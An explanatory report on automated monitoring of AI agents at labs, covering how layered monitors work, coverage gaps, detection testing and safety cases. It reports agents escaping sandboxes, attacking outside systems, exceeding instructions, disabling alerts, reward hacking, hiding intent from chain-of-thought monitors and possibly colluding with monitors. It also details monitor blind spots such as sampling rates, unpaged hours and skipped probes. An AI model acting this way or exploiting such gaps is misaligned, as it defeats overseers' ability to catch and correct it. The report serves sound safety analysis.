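# Automated monitoring of AI agents: gaps in coverage and what they mean for safety cases

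## AI agents, monitors and safety cases

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a company's internal services. The companies that develop the most capable models, called "labs" here, sell agents to customers and also use them for their own coding, experiments and training runs. An agent can delete a file or contact an outside server before anyone has read its output, and it produces far more output than a company's staff could read. Labs therefore run monitors, which are automated systems, mostly other AI models, that review an agent's work and flag suspected misbehaviour to people. Monitors do not cover every agent, and how much that matters depends on what agents can do while unmonitored.

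### One coding task from start to finish

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) follows a small job through each of its steps in Codex, the company's coding agent. He uses the example to illustrate the product, but he sets it in his own working copy of the Codex code, so it resembles an employee's everyday request.

The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. Codex builds the model's prompt by putting other text before this request: general instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the folder it is working in. The model can respond with either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it produces a little reasoning about the task and a request to run a shell command that displays the README.

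The software around the model, not the model itself, runs the command. It then adds the command's output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model, which can output another tool call to edit a file or look at the files again. The loop continues until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, in this case a report that it has added the diagram. By then the main result, the changed file, is already on disk. If the user replies with a complaint, the loop starts again with everything so far still in the prompt.

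The record of one agent's work that builds up in this way is the transcript, which consists of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers is its chain of thought. Anyone who reads the transcript in order can check whether the commands fit the request, which is the purpose of a monitor. The README job leaves a handful of entries, but Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single round.

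The record has limits even in this simple case. Codex sends the user's machine only a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so not everyone who has the transcript can read the chain of thought. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the earlier entries with a shorter list, so a reviewer who wants the full history needs a separately kept log. A tool result contains only the text that came back, so if a command triggered further activity on another machine, the transcript may not show it.

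### Where a lab's agents run

A workload is a category of model use, such as internal coding or a customer's traffic. Several of a lab's workloads fall under internal deployment, which is the lab's use of its own models for its own work, often before release. Agents' access varies a good deal between workloads.

Employees' coding agents can usually read and change company code and reach some internal services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts internal deployments of the company's frontier models among its highest-risk workloads, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has similar worries. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it puts its most autonomous internal agents behind sandboxes (walled-off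 computing environments) or automatic permission checks, and automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

Research jobs resemble coding jobs but last longer, and the agent often has its own share of a computing cluster. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of what such an agent can reach. When the company replayed some earlier internal sessions with new safeguards, the model logged in to other machines under its owner's account without good reason, and tried but failed to enter machines belonging to other employees.

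In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Many of the tasks now involve running code. Anthropic has typically kept this work in sandboxes cut off from its production systems, but isolation varies. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI had to pause frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. Unlike in coding, no employee is waiting for the result of any one attempt, so a strange transcript can easily go unread unless a monitor flags it.

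Capability tests measure the most dangerous things a model could do, so testers run it with some safeguards reduced. They usually run it in a sandbox without internet access, but some tests require a connection, and outside organisations run part of the testing on their own systems. Anthropic thinks tests of hacking skill need particular caution because they reward persistence and ingenuity in working around obstacles, and because testers repeat them many thousands of times.

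Coverage also matters for contractors' conversations with models, which are easy to overlook. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover those chats until April 2026. The main danger in a chat is what the model may tell the person, since it may have few or no tools.

A lab has the least control over agents that run in customers' products. The customer chooses the tools and writes the instructions, so an agent may have access to a single folder or to a whole company network. Some customers also have agreements that the lab will not keep their data.

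### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by models

The contractors' chats lacked protection against misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. For example, someone might ask for help with a biological weapon or malware, and a filter should block the answer. Misbehaviour by the model, by contrast, occurs when the agent does something that its user did not ask for or had forbidden, and it can happen without anyone intending harm.

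Breaking into a stranger's server is misuse if the user ordered it, and misbehaviour if the agent resorted to it to finish some other job. A monitor needs the instructions as well as the action to tell the two apart, which is one reason labs build separate systems for misuse and misbehaviour. Anthropic's misuse filters check the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's tool use and reasoning after the session has ended, looking for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules.

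A lab can also have good reason to switch off safeguards against misuse while it still needs to monitor a model's own conduct. In three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company had removed the models' cyber safeguards to measure their abilities, and a misconfiguration left the test environment open to the internet. Nobody was misusing the models, but a monitor of their own conduct might have helped.

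The most common form of misbehaviour in the labs' own accounts is exceeding authority. In one internal test at OpenAI, a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the contest's rules instead and submitted its results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

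Deception is more worrying than overreach, because an agent that misstates or conceals what it is doing also corrupts the record that the monitor depends on. Overreach does not always involve deception. When the same OpenAI model got round a security scanner in pursuit of other systems' private solutions, it said so openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. A monitor with access to that reasoning can detect such behaviour fairly easily. Detection would be much harder if a model had learned to keep such thoughts out of its chain of thought. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought for this reason, though it found that a fraction of its runs had included such training by accident.

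Sabotage is the most serious kind. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes several ways a model might do lasting harm from inside a lab. It might deliberately underperform on safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code, or poison the data that will train its successors. It might also copy itself out of the company or keep an unauthorised copy running inside it. Anthropic assessed these as possibilities, not as things that have happened.

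Reward hacking, where a model in training finds a way to score well without doing the task, seems to be part of the reason a model would do any of this without a malicious user. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed such cheating, then placed it in simulations where another model simulated every tool. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The result is suggestive, but it comes from simulations and from a company studying its own product, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

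This sort of misbehaviour is often invisible in any single step, because each command may look acceptable even when the whole sequence does something no user would have approved. For this reason, OpenAI moved to monitoring the whole course of a long-running agent's work, and the transcript is the natural unit of review. From here on, "misbehaviour" means misbehaviour by the model, unless the discussion is explicitly about misuse.

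### What a safety case is

A lab can use a monitor to find misbehaviour and to support a public claim that its agents are safe enough. The most developed form for such a claim is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example for a model that anyone can use online.

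- The claim is the level of safety that the developer says it has reached. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.
- The setting covers the system, its safeguards, who has access to it and how long the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account has access, an AI assistant flags suspected violations to staff, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a fixed margin.
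- The argument is the chain of smaller claims that would together establish the main one. Here it is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such harm.
- The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside testers, expert consultations and the like.

The paper does not suggest that a case like its sketch would be good enough in practice. It does insist that a system counts as unsafe until somebody has given convincing reasons to the contrary. A developer has to explain why following its testing procedure makes the risk acceptably low, not just show that it followed the procedure. Labs also publish risk reports, which are assessments of the risk that their models pose and may or may not contain an argument of this kind.

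Safety cases come from safety engineering. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had meant obeying detailed design rules, but a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that the rules made companies think hard enough about their own systems. The method later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works, although most practitioners believe it does, and that critics say it creates false assurance.

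Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering tradition, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests confirm only part of that safety. The objection has become stronger since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents during testing rather than customer use. A safety case that covers a system only from release onward would leave out the workloads where those incidents arose.

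### Four kinds of argument, and the problem of partial monitoring

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways a lab might argue that its AI systems will not cause a catastrophe.

- **Inability:** the systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The evidence is that they fail at specially designed tasks which any dangerous plan would require, even after training on those tasks.
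- **Control:** the systems could not cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around them. This is the kind of argument that rests on monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the systems could cause a catastrophe but will not, because they reliably behave as intended. The difficulty is to show that good behaviour under test will continue in use, and that the model is not merely waiting for a better opportunity.
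- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the systems to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their models grew more capable. Arguing from inability is getting harder, at least for hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of cyber capability that the company's rules class as critical. The incidents of that summer also weakened the argument from trustworthiness. Safety cases therefore depend heavily on control, so it matters which agents the safeguards cover.

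Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer first describe everything it wants to deploy, which may mean millions of running copies of a model together with the software and staff around them. The developer then divides this whole into smaller systems, argues that each is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and considers what they might do in combination. One of their examples of a smaller system is an agent paired with a classifier that monitors its output. An agent without a monitor is also part of the whole, but the argument for the monitored agent does not apply to it.

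Before it revised its approach in the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not apply it to every training run and other use of its models that involved tools. A lab that monitors only some of its agents can limit its safety claim to those agents, which is honest but gives the public no assurance about the rest. It can argue that the unmonitored agents are safe for other reasons, for instance that they are too weak to do harm or have no connection to anything important. Or, if it reviews a random sample, it can try to generalise from the sample to all its agents, which may be reasonable for frequent minor misbehaviour but is much less so for a single disastrous act.

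## How an automated monitor works, from transcript to human response

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its employees use was a single AI model that read finished transcripts and passed suspicious ones to a person. By October, the company had built a chain of four automated stages that can raise an alarm while an agent is still working.

### OpenAI's single reviewer of March 2026

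According to Tarre, the March monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that it ran at maximum reasoning effort, so it produced a long chain of thought before giving a verdict. In five months it reviewed tens of millions of transcripts and gave none the highest severity rating. It rated about 1,000 as moderate, and these went to human reviewers, though many came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke the failures a safeguard should catch.

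Fewer than one transcript in ten thousand reached a person, which could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor rarely detected it when they did. Reviewing at the end of the session was a clearer weakness. If an agent works for hours and does its damage in the first ten minutes, a review that late can only help with the clean-up.

### One transcript in the October system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the newer system as four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. Suppose an agent taking a hacking test inside a sandbox tries to contact an outside server.

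**Logging and selection.** Before any review, software must record what the agent received and produced, and someone must have switched monitoring on for that model and workload. Each step takes few resources compared with the reviews that follow, but a mistake in either makes those reviews useless. The Hugging Face attack began in tests for which OpenAI had not activated its misbehaviour monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. OpenAI now monitors every test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so if the agent in the example runs on such a model, its transcript goes on to review.

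**Activation probes.** A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far and help determine what comes next. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether something concerning is going on. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

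score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A developer finds the weights by training the probe on examples labelled as concerning or harmless. The probe raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also causes more false alarms.

Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. A simple probe adds perhaps a few thousand multiplications per token, which is negligible compared with producing the token, so OpenAI can run its probes on every token a monitored model generates. The company has tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms.

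A probe can miss misbehaviour that is unlike its training examples. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and in the meantime it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag to the next stage. If the probes missed the agent's attempt to get out, the reviewer would have about a 5% chance of seeing it. The sample is more likely to catch repeated misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour occurred in 20 unflagged transcripts, the reviewer would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them.

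Transcripts from reinforcement learning runs on frontier models and from employees' use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the next stage. NDTV Profit gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason, presumably because they would flag so much of this traffic that screening it would save little compute. These workloads therefore get a heavier review that uses more compute.

The next stage is a reviewer model, which resembles the March monitor. It is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. Unlike a probe, it can compare an action with the instructions, so it could determine whether the hacking test allowed outside connections. It needs far more computing power than a probe because a large model has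 to process a long stretch of text for each review.

The monitor also reviews an agent's work after a delay. For frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work because its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is nearly full. An agent may do a great deal between reviews. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes for these workloads.

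**The investigating agent.** If the reviewer flags the transcript, another AI agent investigates. It can look up the purpose of the test, read the monitored agent's whole history across several context windows, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. Such an investigation must cost much more than a single reading, and it is affordable only because few cases get this far.

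For internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs, a further stage compares the transcript with outside evidence, including network logs, other system records and information about past incidents. In the example, the agent's transcript might contain only an error message, while the network log would show whether the connection had gone through. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Alignment reviewers compare reports across many cases to find recurring patterns. For workloads without this stage, the earlier security investigator raises any alert.

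The chain exists because serious misbehaviour is rare and human attention is scarce. If 100 out of a million transcripts contained real misbehaviour, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 100 real cases, only about one in every hundred flags would be genuine. Further stages remove most of the false alarms, but they also lose real cases. If each of the four stages passed on 90% of the genuine cases it received, only about 66% would reach a person. These figures are invented, but in general a stage that improves the quality of alerts can lower the share of misbehaviour that reaches a person.

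### Who gets the alert, and when

A high-priority security alert can page people, interrupting them with an urgent notification. NDTV Profit reports that where paging is on, the alert typically reaches members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes. They examine the evidence and the affected systems and try to contain the incident. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most urgent kind of alert is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity. Some critical alerts now pause a workload automatically during the investigation.

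According to Diario TI, however, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other traffic can page people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. These limits are again meant to keep false alarms from wearing out the people on call. If the agent in the example had broken out of its test on a Friday evening, every automated stage might have worked and still nobody might have looked until Monday, unless the alert was one that triggers an automatic pause. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

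During a training run in September, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment. This is good evidence that the chain from alert to human response can work outside a simulation. But it happened in the one workload with round-the-clock paging, and the model had already reached the internet when the alert went out.

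An agent's own actions can also stop alerts from working. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction about Slack messages applied to them. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to avoid notice, but the effect on the alerts was the same as if it had been.

### Anthropic's two monitors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed automatic offline monitoring for internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, along with checks on proposed code changes and the informal monitoring that comes from staff using the model every day. After that summer's incidents, Anthropic expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

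Anthropic's August risk report describes two monitors that differ mainly in what they can read, according to a summary in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, reads only completions, the text the agent produces, including its reasoning and tool requests. The other, Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts, which contain the user's instructions, the results of tool calls and the rest of the conversation so far. Anthropic applies the completion-only monitor to output that includes extended thinking, its name for a long chain of thought. It uses the Opus 4.8 monitor most heavily on tool calls that could have a real impact, and on much smaller samples of the remaining traffic.

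Leaving out the prompt saves money, because an agent's prompt grows with every step and soon becomes much longer than what the agent adds to it. It may also protect the monitor from text planted in a web page or file to mislead AI systems, because the monitor never sees that text. However, a completion-only monitor can't tell whether an action was authorized, except from any instructions the agent repeats in its reasoning. If an agent writes that it will now delete the old database, the monitor has no other way to know whether the user asked for this or explicitly forbade it.

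A second stage then filters out false positives, leaving about 50 transcripts a week for manual review by AI control researchers, who specialise in keeping AI systems safe even when the systems may not be trustworthy. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months average a similar 46 or so a week. This may be a coincidence, or both companies may set their thresholds by how many transcripts their staff can read. If they do, the number of cases that reach a person is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

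### Reviewing before or after the action

Both companies' systems, as described so far, use offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions after they happen. It can detect harm but cannot block the action that caused it. Blocking monitoring reviews an action before the agent's software carries it out, and can stop it.

Anthropic treats the two separately in its risk reporting. The blocking interventions it lists include blocking classifiers in internal deployments, AI-assisted review of proposed code changes, and sandboxes, which restrict an agent without reviewing it. Blocking review works well for code changes because engineers are used to waiting for approval.

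Blocking review is less suitable for most other actions. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and each check takes five seconds, the checks add 25 minutes to the job. If the monitor wrongly stops 1% of those calls, there will be about three false blocks. A blocking monitor also has to allow or stop each call before the later commands exist, while an offline monitor can review the whole sequence.

OpenAI's automatic pause falls between these two approaches. It can prevent the agent's next action but cannot undo the one that set off the alert. It would therefore be enough to stop an attack that takes many hours, but it would not help if the agent had already wiped a disk.

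Blocking also has a less obvious drawback. OpenAI points out that when safeguards block an agent, the company learns less about what the agent would have done without them. A lab that wants to know this has some reason to let minor misbehaviour continue and study it afterwards, provided the environment really is contained.

### Choosing a model to do the monitoring

A monitor has to understand what it reads, which is a reason to use the strongest model available. OpenAI compared monitors built on the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of its GPT-5.6 model. Diario TI reports that the Sol monitors caught significantly more cases, although OpenAI concedes that Sol had an unfair advantage because the company had optimised the monitoring prompt for it.

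That optimisation suggests that OpenAI relies mainly on Sol. If so, an older model now checks Astra's work. Anthropic similarly still used Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, as one of the two monitors in August. An older model's developers know how it tends to behave and have had time to tune its instructions. Such a model is also less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, but it may be unable to work out what a more capable model's code does.

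Another worry about using the newest model is that it may not report a copy of itself. If a model has begun to pursue aims of its own, another copy may share those aims and let the transcript pass. OpenAI faced this objection in March, when GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring agents that could run on the same model. A researcher who worked on the system agreed that collusion was a real concern and that the company needed to measure it. He still thought the most powerful models were the best choice on balance, because several monitors, including older models, review each transcript, and because the misbehaviour OpenAI actually sees is mostly an obsession with completing the task or seeming to complete it. An agent that cheats to finish a coding job has no particular reason to cover up cheating when it reviews another agent's transcript.

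The argument about motives is plausible, but it partly assumes that the monitors can be trusted, which is the point in dispute. OpenAI knows what kind of misbehaviour its agents engage in largely because its monitors have flagged it, and a monitor that protected other copies of itself would leave the same reassuring record. The argument from several monitors is stronger, since all of them would have to fail together, but they might still do so because models from one company share much of their training data and methods. To settle the matter, a lab has to test whether its monitors flag transcripts it already knows to be bad.

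### How labs test detection

A monitor's detection rate is the share of the harmful transcripts it reviews that it correctly flags. A lab can't calculate this rate on real traffic because nobody knows which of those transcripts are harmful.

One solution is to test monitors on cases where the testers already know what should be flagged. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts of misbehaviour. This gives a clear answer and allows testers to compare different models on the same material. But OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates, as Diario TI notes. The finding that Sol caught significantly more could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 95% to 99%, which would have very different implications for safety.

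In July, OpenAI used recorded cases to test new monitoring for its long-running agents. It reran a model with the new safeguards in a small set of internal environments where the model had earlier misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One of these was a failed attempt to enter other employees' machines, which a stricter judge might have rated as more severe because it would have mattered a great deal if it had succeeded. OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face attack, and the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was also OpenAI's own test of an incident it already understood.

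Staged misbehaviour may also differ from real misbehaviour. Models often recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI studied what happens when they reason about what the test is for. Models that did a lot of this reasoning respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had reason to expect them to behave better under observation. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were informative. But a monitor that is good at spotting misbehaviour in tests could be worse at spotting it in real use.

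A second approach is to compare the monitor with people. As of March, OpenAI's monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they had not reported. This comparison uses real misbehaviour in real work, but it omits the subtle cases for which a lab most needs a monitor, because employees report only what they happen to notice. A perfect result is also weaker evidence when there are few reports. If there had been 30, a monitor that misses nearly one such case in ten could still have flagged them all.

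Audits of current traffic are meant to find what everybody missed. OpenAI includes them among its methods, and the random 5% sample provides a continuous check of the same sort, because anything the reviewer flags that the probes let through is a failure of the probes. Misbehaviour that the reviewer also misses will remain hidden however large the sample is, and very rare failures may not turn up for a long time. OpenAI also warns that its internal traffic reflects how its researchers work, so a result there may not apply to other users.

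Red-teaming is the most deliberate way to look for weaknesses. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents change the task, observe the response and adapt their next attempt, and any failure they provoke can be used to test the monitors. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August. They found several ways for activity to escape review, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of them. Their findings concern the version in use up to 21 July, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from what they published. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but testers may find none only because they ran out of time or ideas.

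### Dependence on a readable chain of thought

Monitoring is much easier if the agent writes down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) notes that a person cannot realistically check more than 10,000 lines of complex code, but models commonly state openly in their reasoning that they intend to cheat, and another model can detect this. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

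If a flag from the monitor lowers a model's reward, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving properly or by not revealing what it does, and training will favour whichever is easier. OpenAI therefore leaves a training sample's reward unchanged when the sample triggers a misbehaviour monitor, and keeps the sample in the training run. The monitoring also runs separately from training, so training does not have to wait for investigations to finish. Anthropic built a classifier for its riskier reinforcement learning environments during the summer and, to avoid the same problem, modified the classifier so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

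The drawback of this restraint is that an attempt that earned a high score by cheating keeps that score, so training may strengthen the cheating even though a monitor detected it. OpenAI tries to address the cheating in other ways, including by improving the reward models, which score attempts in training. A model could learn to hide things from the reward models too, but the monitor would still be kept out of training.

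OpenAI uses the word "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Adversarial tests put a model under unusual pressure, so this is evidence that Astra can evade monitors, not that it does so routinely. But using chain of thought as evidence has always depended on models being unable, or at least not inclined, to control it, and OpenAI can now rely less on their being unable to.

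*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, calls OpenAI's statements about monitorability excellent but argues that they play down how much of it has been lost. In the system card, which reports the company's tests of Astra, OpenAI describes the model's alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour when customers use it at scale. In that setting, OpenAI values monitoring chiefly for making misbehaviour more visible. A loss of monitorability might therefore seem tolerable if Astra is in fact better aligned than earlier models.

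Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol comes from monitoring. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. In simulations of this type, the company takes real tasks and has another language model imitate the tools' responses, so that it can compare different models from the same starting point. Astra could have received half as many flags because it misbehaved half as often, or because it misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitors noticed half as much of it. The first explanation may well account for most of the difference, particularly as OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at staying within its authority, but the flag count cannot separate the two.

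Two parts of the October system can work even if the agent isn't candid. Probes read activations, which may be harder for a model to control than its words, and network logs record connections whether or not the agent mentions them. But the probes aren't used on frontier training runs or internal Codex traffic, and the system checks the logs only after the reviewer and the investigator have found something suspicious. In those workloads, if an agent's reasoning looked innocent and its commands looked routine, the case would end with the reviewer, before the logs were checked.

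## What monitoring coverage means and how to calculate it

Coverage is the share of relevant agent activity that a monitor reviews. It matters because a monitor can do nothing about a transcript it never receives. A coverage figure means little until the lab states what it counted in the numerator and the denominator.

A lab that says it monitors 99% of its traffic might mean that a monitor has read 99% of transcripts, or only that the system could have selected any of that 99% for reading. "Traffic" might mean everything the lab's models produce, or just the work of employees' coding agents. The percentage can change depending on which traffic is counted. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR found 99.2% of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring in July 2026, but put the figure at roughly 75% to 94% for agents that reached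 the company's stronger models through another internal route.

Monitoring coverage has no standard definition. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, describes the common terminology as nascent. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement, including the collection of data, so a lab that stores its agents' logs without ever reading them counts as monitoring them.

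### From eligible to acted on in time

Eligible traffic is the model activity that a monitoring system is set up to review, whether or not the review takes place. The invented figures below are for one month's transcripts at a lab that samples 5% of its eligible traffic.

| Stage | Transcripts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | An agent has done some work |
| Eligible | 950,000 | The system could pick the transcript |
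| Reviewed | 47,500 | A monitor has read it |
| Flagged | 500 | The monitor suspects misbehaviour |
| Escalated | 50 | The case has passed the later filters and reached a person |
| Acted on in time | 40 | Somebody has stepped in before the harm occurred |

This lab's monitoring coverage is 4.75%. It could truthfully report that 95% of its traffic is eligible for monitoring, and a careless reader would mistake that figure for coverage.

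The later rows need to be read differently, because most transcripts are harmless and a lab should therefore hope for a large drop between "reviewed" and "flagged". The count of 500 flags doesn't show how many bad transcripts the monitor read and let through. Judging how well the system protects against harm requires following only the harmful acts through the rows.

### The chance of stopping a harmful act

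For a single harmful act, the calculation is a chain of four probabilities:

chance of stopping the act = coverage × detection × escalation × timely response

Coverage is the chance that the monitor reviews the transcript containing the act. Detection is the chance that the monitor flags the act in a transcript it reviews. Escalation is the chance that a flagged case reaches someone who can intervene. Timely response is the chance that this person, once alerted, intervenes before the harm occurs.

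With invented values of 95%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the result is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.62. Out of 100 harmful acts, the monitor reviews 95 and flags 76. About 68 of those reach a person, who stops about 62. A lab that reported only its 95% coverage would be reporting the highest of the four values. Raising coverage to 100% would increase the result only to about 65%, whereas raising detection from 80% to 95% would increase it to about 73%.

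Each probability has to be conditional on the previous step, so the lab must measure it on cases that reached that step. If staff handle 90% of obvious practice alerts correctly, but the alerts they get in real use are mostly ambiguous, 90% is the wrong number to use. The calculation also requires a figure for every step. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how often those cases pass the later filters, so an outsider can't complete the multiplication.

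The last factor depends heavily on the kind of act. If the harm is complete before an offline monitor reads the transcript, both the factor and the whole product are zero, however good the coverage is. The formula covers only the monitor's contribution, so it leaves out other safeguards, such as a sandbox that might stop an act every monitor missed.

The first factor is easy to get wrong because it is the share of harmful acts that are reviewed, while labs usually know only the share of all activity they review. The two shares are equal if harmful acts are as common in unreviewed activity as in reviewed activity, and there is often good reason to doubt that.

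### Tokens, transcripts, workloads and actions

Coverage as a share of all activity depends on the unit used to measure activity. Suppose a lab runs 990 coding sessions of 10,000 tokens each and 10 research runs of a million tokens each. If it monitors all the coding sessions and none of the research runs, it covers 99% of its transcripts, about 50% of its tokens and one of its two workloads.

Counting transcripts gives a two-minute fix the same weight as a two-day research run. Counting tokens comes closer to measuring the amount of work, but it can count the same text many times. Each step resends the whole prompt, so the model processes the first instruction in a session of 300 tool calls about 300 times. A lab that counts prompt tokens therefore gives long sessions far more weight than a lab that counts only what the agent wrote.

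According to rud.is, roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent software at some point reach the monitor that reads prompts as well as completions. Because this figure counts tokens, we can't use it to work out what share of sessions the monitor read in full, or what share of dangerous tool calls it read.

Counting monitored workloads is useful for finding gaps, because a workload with no monitor stands out in a list. But the count is a crude measure of protection, since a workload counts as covered whether its monitor reads every transcript or only one in 500.

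A narrower option is to count only the actions that could do damage. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) defines coverage as the share of "risky turns", the steps at which an agent used a risky tool, that the monitor scored. In one of its test cases, the monitor scored one of three risky turns, a coverage of 0.333, and missed a transfer and the deletion of a record. The paper's automatic check blocks a run with a gap like this. The paper also warns that coverage measures only whether the monitor scored a turn, not whether it judged the turn correctly.

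This seems the best of the simple measures for an agent with a few well-defined tools. It is harder to apply to a coding agent, because someone has to decide beforehand which tools are risky, and a shell can do almost anything. Counting every shell command as risky makes the measure little better than counting all tool calls. To count only some, the lab needs a reliable way to recognise the risky ones, which is much of what the monitor is meant to do.

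### Weighting coverage by risk

Risk-weighted coverage is the share of the total expected harm that lies in activity the monitor reviews. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful act multiplied by how bad it would be. For a lab with several workloads, the calculation is:

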